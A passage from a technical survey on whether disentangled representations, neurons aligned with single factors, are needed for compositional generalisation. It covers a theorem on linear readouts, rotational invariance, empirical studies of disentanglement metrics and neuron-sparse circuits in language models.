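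3. The shortest segment for shape runs from the red circle to a mixture of the two squares, in which the blue square has some share $\lambda$. If the training set contains the blue circle instead of the blue square, the segment runs from the red square to a mixture of the two circles, in which the blue circle has share $\gamma$. Both segments are the same multiple of the shape weights. Comparing how the colour score changes along them gives $-2\lambda = 2\gamma$. Shares cannot be negative, so both are zero.
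4. The segment therefore joins the red circle directly to the red square. Repeating the argument for blue objects gives a segment of the same length and direction, so changing the shape always adds the same vector. This is the sum in the theorem.
5. Changing the colour leaves the shape score the same, so the shift for colour is perpendicular to the shape weights, which point along the shift for shape.

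Uselis and colleagues write out the details for the small training sets. The reasoning also works for the large ones, because a training set with one more than half of the combinations can consist of all the circles and a single square.

The converse also holds. If the representation is a sum with perpendicular shifts, readouts trained on any permitted set classify every combination correctly and agree with one another. No circle is closer to a square than the square's counterpart, the circle that matches it in every other factor. Differences in the other factors are perpendicular to the shift for shape, so by Pythagoras's theorem they only add distance. A single pair of counterparts in the training set is therefore enough to determine the boundary. The combinations form $2^{k-1}$ such pairs for each factor, so any selection of $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations must include at least one complete pair.

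### How many dimensions are needed

Divisibility alone requires at least as many dimensions as factors. Each binary factor adds one flat boundary, and the boundaries together must divide activity space into $2^k$ regions. In $d$ dimensions, $k$ boundaries create at most

$$\sum_{r=0}^{d}\binom{k}{r}$$

regions, which is less than $2^k$ whenever $d < k$. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three binary factors have eight combinations.

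The bound does not depend on how many values each factor has, because one direction can hold any number of values, for instance as the numbers 1 to $n$. For a point at position $x$ along this direction, the readout gives value $j$ the score $2jx - j^2$, which is highest for the value closest to $x$. If every readout has to give one fixed score for a match and another for a mismatch, ten factors with ten values each need 91 dimensions instead of 10.

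A layer in superposition has more features than dimensions, so it cannot meet this bound for all its features at once.

### Rotating the layer

Let $Q$ be a rotation. The rotated representation is still a sum, since $Qz_c = \sum_i Qu_{i,c_i}$, and the shifts are still perpendicular, since $(Qa)^\top(Qd) = a^\top d$. Each step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of the training points to the weights, so if we rotate the points and the starting weights by $Q$, the weights stay rotated by $Q$ throughout training. Predictions for unseen combinations are therefore the same at every step.

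*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) defines a learning method as rotationally invariant if rotating all its training and test inputs leaves its predictions unchanged. Ordinary logistic regression and max-margin classifiers have this property. So do multilayer networks trained by plain gradient descent, if their starting weights are drawn from a rotationally symmetric distribution. The argument about rotation therefore also applies to nonlinear readouts, which the theorem does not cover.

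Suppose we train a shape readout on three corners of the square of shape and colour (the red square, blue square and red circle) and test it on the fourth, the blue circle. In the aligned square, the training points are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The shortest segment between the classes runs from (−1, 1) to (1, 1), so the weights are (1, 0). The blue circle, at (−1, −1), gets a score of −1, which is correct. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the training points are (0, 1.41), (1.41, 0) and (−1.41, 0), and the weights become (0.71, 0.71). The blue circle moves to (0, −1.41) and still scores −1. The readout generalises equally well from two pure neurons and from two neurons that mix both factors, although MIG is 1 for the first code and 0 for the second.

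Single-factor neurons are sufficient but not necessary. If every neuron in a layer encodes one factor, changing the shape and changing the colour affect different neurons, so the representation is a sum of a shape part and a colour part, and the two changes shift it in perpendicular directions. Infinitely many other orientations of the representation also meet these conditions, and nearly all of them mix factors in every neuron.

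A perfect neuron-aligned score does not guarantee generalisation to new combinations. In the tetrahedron, with neurons $s$, $c$ and $sc$, MIG is 1 even though the third neuron encodes an interaction. If we withhold the blue circle from training, the red circle is equally far from both squares, so the shortest segment from it to the line between the squares ends at their midpoint. The shape weights are then proportional to (2, −1, 1), and the readout classifies the blue circle as a square. The third neuron receives weight because it helps to separate the three training points, but its contribution has the wrong sign for the blue circle.

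### When the shifts are not perpendicular

Rotation preserves the angle between the factor directions, but other linear changes to the layer can alter it. Suppose the representation is an exact sum, and the shifts for shape and colour have equal length but meet at some other angle. The table gives the withheld combination's score as a fraction of a support vector's score. A negative value means the readout misclassifies the combination.

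| Angle between the shifts towards "square" and "red" | Blue circle or red square withheld | Red circle or blue square withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1 | 0 |
| 80° | 1 | 0.65 |
| 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 100° | 0.65 | 1 |
| 120° | 0 | 1 |
| 130° | −0.29 | 1 |

At 120 degrees, the blue circle lies on the decision boundary. Let the step from the centre towards "square" be (1, 0) and the step towards "red" be (−0.5, 0.87). The red square is then at (0.5, 0.87) and the red circle at (−1.5, 0.87), so the boundary for shape is the vertical line halfway between them, x = −0.5. The blue circle, at (−0.5, −0.87), is on this line.

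Between 60 and 120 degrees, the readouts correctly classify whichever combination is withheld. Transferability therefore does not require a right angle, but stability does, because at any other angle the boundary depends on which combination is withheld. At 80 degrees, for instance, the shape weights we get by withholding the blue circle differ in direction by 10 degrees from those we get by withholding the red circle.

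If one shift is much longer than the other, smaller departures from a right angle cause errors. The shape readout's boundary lies halfway between the two red points, so the readout misclassifies the blue circle once changing the colour moves the shape score by more than half as much as changing the shape does. When the colour shift is five times as long as the shape shift, this happens at any angle above about 96 degrees.

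The additive form is also stricter than transfer requires. If the interaction neuron in the tetrahedron has activity $\gamma\, sc$, the readouts classify every withheld combination correctly as long as $\gamma$ is below about 0.71. At $\gamma = 0.5$, linear factorisation gives an $R^2$ of 0.89, so the code violates the theorem's stability requirement but still generalises.

### Learning methods that depend on the neuron axes

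Some learning methods are not rotationally invariant. Ng's main example is logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which limits the sum of the absolute weights and so favours readouts that use few neurons. If a single input determines the label, the number of training examples this method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. For any rotationally invariant method, it grows at least linearly in the worst case. In a simulation with 100 training examples and one relevant input among up to 1,000, the error of the L1 method stayed low, while the error with a rotationally invariant L2 penalty approached chance. A sparse readout can therefore learn from fewer examples if the factors line up with single neurons, but this does not make such alignment necessary for generalising to new combinations.

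Adam is another, more common exception. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that, for linear classifiers, Adam converges to the separator that maximises the margin for a given size of the largest weight. Gradient descent instead maximises the margin for a given sum of squared weights, and that sum does not change when the weights are rotated. According to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), Adam can reach the same separator as gradient descent on some datasets if it processes one example at a time.

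For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and the training set contains only a square and a circle, on opposite sides of the origin. The line joining them is at 30 degrees to the first neuron's axis. Gradient descent gives weights along this line. The separator from the theorem about Adam weights both neurons equally, so its direction is 15 degrees away from the line. If we rotate the layer until the line is at 45 degrees, both methods give the same direction, even though both neurons are then completely mixed. Adam's dependence on the axes is therefore not a general bias towards pure neurons.

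The effect can be large in nonlinear networks. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, trained small ReLU networks to separate two classes of points in a plane. Adam learned a curved boundary close to the best possible one on the original data, but after they rotated the data by less than six degrees, it learned a straight boundary worse than the one gradient descent found. They also showed how to choose coordinates from the gradients so that Adam's results no longer depend on the rotation. Their experiment shows that two layers with the same geometry can lead to different results when Adam trains the layers that follow, although it did not test unseen combinations of factors.

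### What pretrained image encoders look like

Uselis and colleagues checked about 30 pretrained image encoders against the theorem's conditions. The CLIP and SigLIP models learn from images with captions. Each has an image encoder and a text encoder, and training makes the vectors for an image and its caption similar. Users can therefore use the text encoder's vector for "a photo of a cat" as the weights of a linear readout for cats, which is close to the theorem's setting. The DINO models learn from images alone.

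The main tests used three sets of images that cover every combination of the chosen factor values:

| Dataset | Images | Factors | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUG-Animal | rendered animals | character, background, size, texture | 39,168 |
| dSprites | simple flat shapes | shape, size, colour, orientation, horizontal and vertical position | 180,000 |
| MPI3D | photographs of a robot arm holding an object | object colour, shape and size, camera height, background colour, two arm positions | 64,800 |

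The encoders met both conditions only partly. Their linear factorisation $R^2$ of 0.4 to 0.6 was above the random baseline but far from 1. The average cosines between directions for different factors correspond to an angle of about 84 degrees, compared with 71 degrees in a randomly initialised encoder.

To measure compositional generalisation, they trained one linear readout per factor on 10% of the combinations and averaged the readouts' accuracy on unseen ones. On all three datasets, encoders with a higher $R^2$ tended to have higher accuracy, and the randomly initialised encoder was near the bottom on both. The pattern held when they trained on between 0.1% and 99.9% of the combinations, although it flattened where accuracy was close to perfect. It also held when they took the readout weights from captions, including on ImageNet-AO, a set of images of unusual adjective–noun pairs.

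This agrees with the theory, but the evidence is weaker than the number of encoders suggests. Uselis and colleagues present the relationship as scatter plots without a correlation coefficient, and they did not change any encoder's geometry to test whether its accuracy changed too. They also compute $R^2$ using only the directions that the readouts use, so poorly trained readouts could lower both the accuracy and the $R^2$. They trained these readouts with Adam, while the theorem is about gradient descent.

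About half of the variance in the relevant directions does not fit the sum. Uselis and colleagues concluded that this remainder had no particular structure because it was spread over many directions. But they had already rescaled the data to equal variance in every direction. No direction can then contribute more than its equal share, so a remainder of half the variance has to occupy at least half of the directions, even if it comes from interactions between factors.

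In a separate experiment, they removed the encoder and adjusted the points directly, together with the readouts, until the readouts classified the factors well. In most settings, $R^2$ was at least 0.7, and the directions for different factors became closer to perpendicular as the number of factors grew. These runs did not test unseen combinations. The geometry can therefore arise from ordinary classification training, and finding it in a network does not show that pressure to generalise produced it.

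The experiment also tested the bound on dimensions. With the cross-entropy loss, the points needed about as many dimensions as there were factors. With a loss like SigLIP's, which treats every factor value as a separate yes-or-no question, they needed about twice as many.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem describes the limit of training, which readouts approach slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that, for almost all datasets, the distance from the max-margin direction shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps. After a million steps, the distance is therefore still about half what it was after a thousand. Trained readouts can be some way from the separator in the proof even when their training loss is tiny.

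Soudry and colleagues point out that if gradient descent adjusts the intercept $b$ like any other weight, the limit minimises $\|w\|^2 + b^2$ instead of $\|w\|^2$. The result then depends on where the points lie relative to the origin. If we centre the aligned square at (10, 10) and withhold the blue circle, the shape weights become proportional to (1, −0.90), and the readout classifies the blue circle as a square. Subtracting the mean of the training points before training corrects the error. Rotation does no harm in either case, but a perfect rectangle guarantees generalisation only if the points are suitably centred.

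Exact stability is the strongest assumption. Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation and suggest that future work should allow small differences between readouts. They show that without it, even perfect linear classification of every combination does not imply that the representation is a sum. In their counterexamples with two factors in three dimensions, $R^2$ ranges from 0.32 to 0.83 although the readouts make no errors. An encoder with an $R^2$ of 0.5 could therefore generalise well, but the theorem gives no estimate of its accuracy.

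Whether the shifts need to be perpendicular depends on how the readout is trained. If the representation is an exact sum, we can calculate the missing point by adding the red circle to the blue square and subtracting the red square. A readout trained on all four points then classifies the blue circle correctly even when the angle between the shifts is 130 degrees. Uselis and colleagues also point out that, for factors with any number of values, a researcher who knows the vectors for those values can construct suitable readouts whether or not the shifts are perpendicular. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) reports that such vectors, recovered from encoders including CLIP and DINOv2, are enough to recognise unseen pairings of attributes and objects.

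The proof also covers only binary factors. The survey extends the proof's conditions to factors with up to 68 values, which is natural but not justified by the theorem.

A more practical limitation is that the encoder stays fixed while only the readouts change. A real encoder learns from one dataset, and it is often difficult to get it to place an image of an unseen combination correctly in activity space. The theorem describes the correct position, but not how to achieve it through training. In controlled experiments, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that the diversity of the training data mattered for generalisation, and that simply adding more data was not enough.

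### Scenes with several objects

The theorem is about recognising which factor values are present, and a sum of single-factor responses is not enough to tell which values belong to the same object. Suppose a scene's representation is the sum of its objects' representations. With neurons $s$ and $c$ only, a red square next to a blue circle and a blue square next to a red circle both give (0, 0). Rotating the layer cannot separate the two scenes. An interaction neuron $sc$ can, because its total is 2 for the first scene and −2 for the second.

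*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) found that CLIP's representations of two-object scenes are approximately sums of object representations, with an $R^2$ of 0.75 to 0.84 on one set of rendered images. However, CLIP builds an object's representation from its colour and shape differently for different combinations, which probably explains why its image and text representations of new objects do not match. Small transformers trained from scratch on enough combinations did learn to match attributes with objects in new cases. The successful ones combined the factors by multiplication, so generalisation on this task depended on nonlinear mixing.

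## Do disentanglement scores predict generalisation in practice?

Some researchers find that networks with higher disentanglement scores do better on unseen combinations of factors, others find no relationship, and a few find a negative one. They disagree partly because they score different layers, use different readouts and withhold different combinations from training.

### Adding colours to the training data

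del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025), in *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, trained a transformer on rendered scenes of 3 to 10 cubes, cylinders and spheres. The transformer received each image with a text description that hid some of the objects' properties, and had to fill them in. For cubes and cylinders, the training scenes contained only some of the combinations of shape and colour, and one of the two test sets contained the others. The researchers then varied the number of colours while keeping the number of training samples at 75,000. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

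| Colours in training | Shape, seen combinations | Shape, unseen | Colour, seen | Colour, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.6 | 0.6 | 94.1 | 50.5 |
| 27 | 96.9 | 1.5 | 91.7 | 67.5 |
| 64 | 96.9 | 48.5 | 90.8 | 73.0 |
| 125 | 96.1 | 81.8 | 89.0 | 67.0 |
| 216 | 96.3 | 90.0 | 88.1 | 77.9 |

Random guessing among three shapes would be right 33% of the time, so an accuracy of 0.6% means the transformer was making a systematic mistake. It had probably learned to infer shape from colour, and answered "cylinder" for a cube in a colour it had seen only on cylinders. More data of the same kind did not help, but with 216 colours, a quarter of the data was enough for 81% accuracy on unseen combinations.

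del Río and colleagues computed DCI disentanglement and completeness for the vectors from which the transformer predicts each property. For the shape vectors, both scores rose with the number of colours, as accuracy did. For the colour vectors, both scores fell, although colour accuracy on unseen combinations rose by 27 points overall. Part of this fall may have nothing to do with mixing. The researchers made new colours by dividing the red, green and blue channels more finely, from two levels each to six. A vector that distinguishes 216 colours probably spreads this information over more neurons, which lowers completeness.

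They also computed a parallelism score, which had a correlation of 0.73 with shape accuracy on unseen combinations across all their training sets. The supplement gives a separate correlation for each way they changed the data: 0.76 for more colours, 0.69 for fewer colours per image and 0.73 for random shifts in hue. Neither the paper nor the supplement gives a correlation with colour accuracy. The colour vectors are therefore only a partial example of a neuron-aligned score failing to detect structure. DCI fell while generalisation improved, but nobody has shown that these vectors had the parallel directions that would explain the improvement.

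The result for shape could also arise because the transformer infers shape from colour. Its shape vectors for a red cube and a red cylinder would then be almost the same, and the difference between them would be mostly noise. This mistake would cause both low parallelism and low accuracy. The mutual information between shape and colour in the training data was about as good a predictor, with a correlation of −0.79.

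### Evidence for a link

Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2024), in *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*, found that CLIP models that were more accurate on unusual adjective-noun pairs tended to have more disentangled embeddings, for both captions and images, on several metrics including DCI. They generated images of pairs drawn from 140 adjectives and 1,000 object names, and had people remove images that did not show the right object and attribute. They also removed pairs whose two words occurred together in a caption from any of several public training collections. About 60,000 images of 23,000 pairs remained. Each model had to choose the right pair for an image from about 21,000 candidates, using captions as the readout. The caption search did not cover OpenAI's private training data or the WebLI dataset, so some pairs may have been familiar to some models. Uselis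 and colleagues also object that the analysis assumes an embedding is a sum of one part per word, which need not be true.

Alignment with the neuron axes cannot explain why these models generalise. CLIP compares images with captions by cosine similarity, so applying the same rotation to all the embeddings can change DCI without changing any of the model's answers. The correlation must come from something else that varies with DCI. One candidate is the quality of the training data, since Abbasi and colleagues found that a model trained on a filtered dataset beat one trained on the unfiltered version, which had 7 billion more images.

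Individual neuron axes are more meaningful in a VAE than in a large pretrained layer, because the VAE's training penalty applies to each unit of the compressed layer separately. A VAE code typically has about ten units for five to seven factors, while a CLIP embedding has hundreds of coordinates. Joshi and colleagues showed that adding mixed neurons can raise DCI disentanglement even when the layer as a whole is no less mixed. The same score can therefore mean different things for small codes and large pretrained layers, so a correlation between score and generalisation in one setting is weak evidence about the other.

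Mahon and colleagues tested small codes. They withheld every image with a certain combination of shape and size, trained a VAE on the rest, and then trained a nonlinear readout on the codes of those same training images. On rendered 3D shapes, the readout identified shape and size in random test images with at least 89% accuracy, corrected for chance, for all six VAE methods. On the withheld combinations, it identified both factors 30% of the time with the best method and 15% with the β-VAE. On the other two datasets, accuracy for both factors together was close to chance.

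These are the correlations between some of the metrics and accuracy on the withheld combinations:

| Metric | 3D shapes only | All three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron classification (SNC) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| DCI completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| MIG | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| DCI informativeness | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| SAP | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Neuron knockout (NK) | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

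Because the networks almost always failed on two of the datasets, most of the evidence comes from the 3D shapes. SNC has the highest correlation with generalisation there, but completeness and MIG are close behind. NK, which is also strict, comes below informativeness, a score that depends much less on alignment. DCI disentanglement, which directly penalises neurons for mixing factors, has the lowest correlation. Mahon and colleagues did not include parallelism or any other measure of subspace geometry, so their comparison cannot show whether the better VAEs generalised because factors matched neurons or because the factors were well separated in some orientation.

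A seventh method, MTD, uses labels to give each factor its own group of neurons. It was at least 95% accurate on random test images from all three datasets, but no better than chance at identifying both factors in the withheld combinations. Training a network to be modular on some combinations does not ensure that it will encode new ones correctly.

For sequence models, *When Does Disentanglement Enable Compositional Generalization?* reports a correlation of about 0.9 between MIG and accuracy on SCAN, a benchmark in which networks translate simple commands into actions. But this correlation comes from only four test splits, and with so few points, unrelated quantities would correlate at least this strongly, in either direction, about one time in ten.

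A subspace-based score gives a similar result. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, trained six vision transformers, five of them already pretrained, to judge whether two objects had the same shape and colour. Each shape appeared in only two colours. The researchers then searched for a rotation that isolated a subspace for shape or colour, replaced its contents with those from another image, and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. Models in which this worked more often were more accurate on unseen pairs of shape and colour, but also on familiar pairs and on entirely new shapes and colours. A replacement can succeed only if the model is able to do the task, so some of this correlation is built into the score.

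Lepori and colleagues also tried to cause disentanglement by adding a loss while training a transformer from scratch. The loss pushed shape information into one subspace of a layer, such as the first half of its neurons, and colour information into the complementary subspace. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 76.0% to 86.1%, but accuracy on the training images rose even more, from 77.3% to 97.3%. A different loss, which controlled only the order in which the transformer compared parts of the image, raised accuracy on unseen pairs to 92.3%. The disentanglement loss helped the transformer learn the task, but the experiment does not show a separate benefit for unseen pairs.

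### Evidence against a link

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) raised early doubts in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*. They withheld combinations of factors from VAEs and measured how well the decoder, which rebuilds the image, could draw them. As Mahon and colleagues describe the results, the models failed almost completely, and more disentangled models did no better. Mahon and colleagues object that this test depends on the decoder and that pixel error is a poor measure of image quality. A 2022 study by Montero's group also found that disentanglement and the ability to compose were largely independent. According to *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), later work by the group showed that highly disentangled models could still fail when the factors interact.

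Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, avoided the decoder problem by training simple linear readouts. They first trained two kinds of VAE on a random 10% of the combinations in each of two image sets, then trained the readouts with a few hundred labelled images and tested them on the other 90% of combinations. SAP, MIG, DCI and a fourth metric were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with accuracy, except for a weak positive correlation for DCI on photographs of a robot arm. Increasing $\beta$, the weight of the training penalty, generally raised the disentanglement scores but lowered accuracy, and the networks mostly did best with no penalty.

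However, the penalty both encourages alignment and limits how much information the code can hold. A strongly penalised VAE may generalise badly because it has discarded information that the readout needs. This would produce a negative correlation even if alignment were harmless or useful.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Vector-based Representation is the Key*, used the same kind of test and showed how far DCI and generalisation can diverge. They started with an artificial code that contained the true factor values and damaged it in two ways:

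| Code | DCI | Classification accuracy | Regression $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True factor values | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Multiplied by a random invertible matrix | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Different scale and offset for training and test images | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

The matrix mixes all the factors in every neuron but does not harm the readouts. Changing the scale and offset between the two sets of images keeps one factor per neuron, but makes a readout trained on one set wrong for the other. Computing DCI on only one set cannot reveal this problem. Real encoders may have the same problem when they map an unseen combination of factors to the wrong part of activity space.

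Yang and colleagues then compared trained networks that represented each factor by one number with ones that used a vector of several numbers. With vectors, the DCI of one VAE method on rendered 3D shapes fell from 0.65 to 0.31, but its classification accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 0.47 to 0.98. Among the methods that used single numbers, the one with the highest DCI also had the highest accuracy. DCI can therefore be informative for comparing codes of the same size, but it can be misleading when the sizes differ.

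*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) gives another example of a mixed but orderly code. The training images showed objects whose size was correlated with the viewing angle, and the trained networks mixed these two factors in two units. The networks still placed unseen combinations of size and angle sensibly among the seen ones, and could generate images of them. The researchers used a linear regression with 100 labelled images to map the mixed pair of units to the true factors.

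### When later layers mix the factors again

A network can also fail to generalise when its factors start out perfectly disentangled. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained networks to take two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and draw a blurred spot (a Gaussian bump) at that position in an image of $N \times N$ pixels. Separate neurons encoded $x$ and $y$, and in one version the input was just two neurons, one for each coordinate. The training data included every value of $x$ and every value of $y$, but no position inside a large square in the middle of the image.

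Inside that square, the networks usually drew several bumps instead of one. Liang and colleagues found that this output was close to the sum of two others. The networks produced one when given the correct $x$ and an average of the codes for $y$, and the other when given the correct $y$ and an average of the codes for $x$. The networks had memorised their training images and were overlaying those that matched one coordinate.

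To see where the separation broke down, the researchers measured how each layer's activity shifted after a small change in $x$ or $y$. If $g_{xx}$ and $g_{yy}$ are the squared lengths of the two shifts and $g_{xy}$ is their dot product, their score is

$$1 - \frac{|g_{xy}|}{g_{xx}+g_{yy}}$$

This score is 1 if the shifts are perpendicular and cannot fall below 0.5. Both the score and the accuracy of linear probes for $x$ and $y$ declined from layer to layer. Activity space also became especially distorted for positions in the missing square. The score's decline was mostly gradual, so the loss of right angles may be only part of the explanation.

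Drawing is also harder than recognising. Each pixel in a picture of a bump should be bright only when both coordinates are right, so the picture is not the sum of a part for $x$ and a part for $y$. The output neurons need nonlinear mixed selectivity, and the network has to learn the interaction between $x$ and $y$ from the positions it is trained on. A linear readout that reports $x$ or $y$ doesn't need this interaction.

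Liang and colleagues found two remedies. The first was to turn each value of $x$ and each value of $y$ into its own $N \times N$ pattern before further processing, with two penalties to keep the patterns simple. One penalty favoured patterns of low rank, which are built from few components, and the other discouraged patterns that singled out individual positions. The networks then learned stripe-like patterns. Networks trained with both penalties did best on unseen positions, while those trained with neither had the lowest error on seen positions and the highest on unseen ones.

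The second remedy changed only the training data. It added images that each encoded a single coordinate, with a vertical stripe for a value of $x$ or a horizontal stripe for a value of $y$. Networks trained only on the $2N$ stripes drew two stripes crossing at the right place for combinations absent from the training data. Adding some bumps from outside the missing region made them draw only the bump. Networks trained on this mixture needed about $9N$ images to reach 90% accuracy, while the number needed without stripes grew in proportion to $N^3$.

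Both remedies teach the network what each coordinate looks like in the image. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the task is a toy and do not expect the remedies to work everywhere. But the failures still show that a perfect score for one layer does not guarantee generalisation by the whole network, and they support the objection to Montero and colleagues' test, since the decoder may cause a bad drawing.

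### Class-selective units

Older studies of image classifiers tested whether a network benefits from units that respond mainly to one class, such as dogs. A class is an output label rather than a latent factor, and these studies mostly used ordinary test images, so they are only indirect evidence about new combinations of factors. Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, switched off parts of trained networks and measured the loss of accuracy. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, switching off more selective feature maps tended to reduce accuracy less, with a rank correlation of −0.43. This effect came almost entirely from the early layers. Networks that relied less on single directions also generalised better.

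Other experiments with the same method produced different results. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe one in which switching off many units together suggested that class selectivity was useful, and another in which units selective for line orientation were more important than other units. They point out that removing one unit can be misleading if others carry the same information. Removal also shows only what a trained network uses, not whether it had to learn selective units.

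Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss that could raise or lower class selectivity. According to the summary in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they found that networks did not need to learn class selectivity and that it sometimes made them worse. A successor, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), found that selective units did matter during the first epochs of training. It also describes a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos in which more selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, while less selectivity made them more robust to natural disturbances of the images. Even for this one kind of selectivity, the benefit depended on the stage of training and on the test.

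### Where the disagreements come from

The table sorts the main results by what the researchers scored and how they tested it.

| Study | Layer | Metric | Readout | Unseen combinations | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| del Río and colleagues | shape vectors | parallelism | the network's own | certain pairs of shape and colour | positive |
| del Río and colleagues | colour vectors | DCI | the network's own | the same | opposite trends |
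| Abbasi and colleagues | CLIP embeddings | several, including DCI | captions | rare adjective–noun pairs | positive |
| Lepori and colleagues | transformer layers | success of replacing subspaces | the network's own | most pairs of shape and colour | positive |
| Mahon and colleagues | VAE code | SNC, MIG and others | nonlinear | one pair of shape and size at a time | positive, mainly on one dataset |
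| Montero and colleagues (2021) | VAE code | one disentanglement metric | decoder | combinations chosen by hand | none |
| Xu and colleagues | VAE code and its neighbours | SAP, MIG, DCI and another | linear or decision trees | a random 90% | none or negative, with one weak exception |
| Yang and colleagues | codes of different sizes | DCI and others | linear | a random 90% | depends on the size and the task |

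Results depend heavily on the type of test split. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) ranks splits by how many factors of a test combination the network has already seen together. If training covers every pair of values and only larger combinations are new, a network can treat each pair as a single unit and still pass the test. It has to separate two factors only if the test includes new pairs.

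Xu and colleagues used an easier split than Mahon and colleagues, who completely removed a pair of shape and size. In Xu and colleagues' set of simple flat shapes, each such pair occurs in 10,240 images, so a random tenth of the data contains about 1,000 images of each pair. In one of their unpenalised VAEs, a linear readout of the code was 70.9% accurate on combinations the VAE had seen and 71.0% accurate on those it had not. The test therefore mainly measured how much a readout could learn from 500 labels, which may be why the disentanglement scores did not predict the results.

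Accuracy also depends on which layer is used. In the same VAE, classification accuracy on unseen combinations of factors was 71% from the code, 84% from the layer before it and 98% from the layer after it. Researchers usually compute disentanglement scores on the code, but in this case it gave the lowest accuracy of the three layers. Low accuracy from the code does not show that the whole network generalises badly.

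Xu and colleagues prefer simple readouts because a powerful one with enough labels could succeed even on raw pixels. They found much the same pattern with decision trees as with linear readouts. In Mahon and colleagues' harder test, however, linear readouts were rarely better than chance at identifying both factors, while nonlinear ones succeeded up to 30% of the time. The correlations with SNC and MIG therefore come from codes that mostly needed a nonlinear readout, which the theorem about linear readouts does not cover.

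The positive results do not show whether alignment with individual neurons or some other kind of structure predicts generalisation. A fair comparison would compute a neuron-aligned score and a rotation-independent one on the same layers, for codes of equal size, and check which better predicts accuracy on new pairs. Del Río and colleagues came closest by computing both DCI and parallelism, but they reported a correlation with accuracy only for parallelism, and only for shape.

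## What is gained when factors do line up with single neurons?

Having factors line up with single neurons helps when only a few neurons are available at a time, for example to a researcher who inspects them one by one or to a later layer with few connections. It doesn't help a readout that can use every neuron, because such a readout loses nothing when the layer rotates.

### Reading and editing single neurons

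In the aligned square of shape and colour, we can change the shape from square to circle by reversing the sign of neuron 1. In the square rotated by 45 degrees, we have to subtract 1.41 from both neurons, and we have to work out that change first. The difference grows with the size of the layer. A linear map from 4,096 neurons to ten factors has 40,960 weights, while a list of ten aligned neurons has ten entries. We still have to find and name those neurons, for instance by looking at the inputs that activate each one most.

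Some behaviours of language models depend on few enough neurons for this to be practical. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate each neuron's effect on the choice of verb, then kept the most important neurons and fixed each of the others at its average activity. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved the model's preference for the right verb almost completely. Circuits built from neurons just after the nonlinearity were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the layer's output, which are weighted sums of those neurons.

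Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched the same family of models without choosing behaviours in advance. Over ten million prompts, they grouped neurons that often influenced the same predictions. After "an", one group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that start with a vowel. Removing these six changed the model's predictions strongly, with a median KL divergence of 4.99 between the old and new probabilities. Removing all of the 86,016 neurons in those layers except these six and four generally active ones changed the predictions much less, with a median of 0.053.

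Removing any one of the six neurons did almost no damage, so the factor corresponds to a small group of neurons with overlapping roles rather than to a single neuron. Such groups also fall far short of explaining the whole model. They explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%.

### Fewer connections

Suppose 100 neurons encode 100 factors and a task depends on five of those factors. A readout needs only five connections if each factor is aligned with a neuron, but all 100 after a typical rotation of the code. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, point out that a mixed code can therefore make the correct solution impossible for a readout limited to a few neurons. In their simulation, a sparse readout of the aligned code did best when the task depended on 5% of the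 factors and there were very few training examples, but the advantage disappeared with more examples.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, set all but the largest weights throughout the network to zero after every training step, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. On simple Python tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss. In one task, a model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responded to both kinds of mark, and another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then copied the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The complete circuit had nine connections.

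Gao and colleagues call models with these readable neurons extremely inefficient to train and run, and think the models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also limited activity to about a quarter of the units, so sparse connections may not be the only reason the neurons were easy to interpret.

### Single units and face neurons

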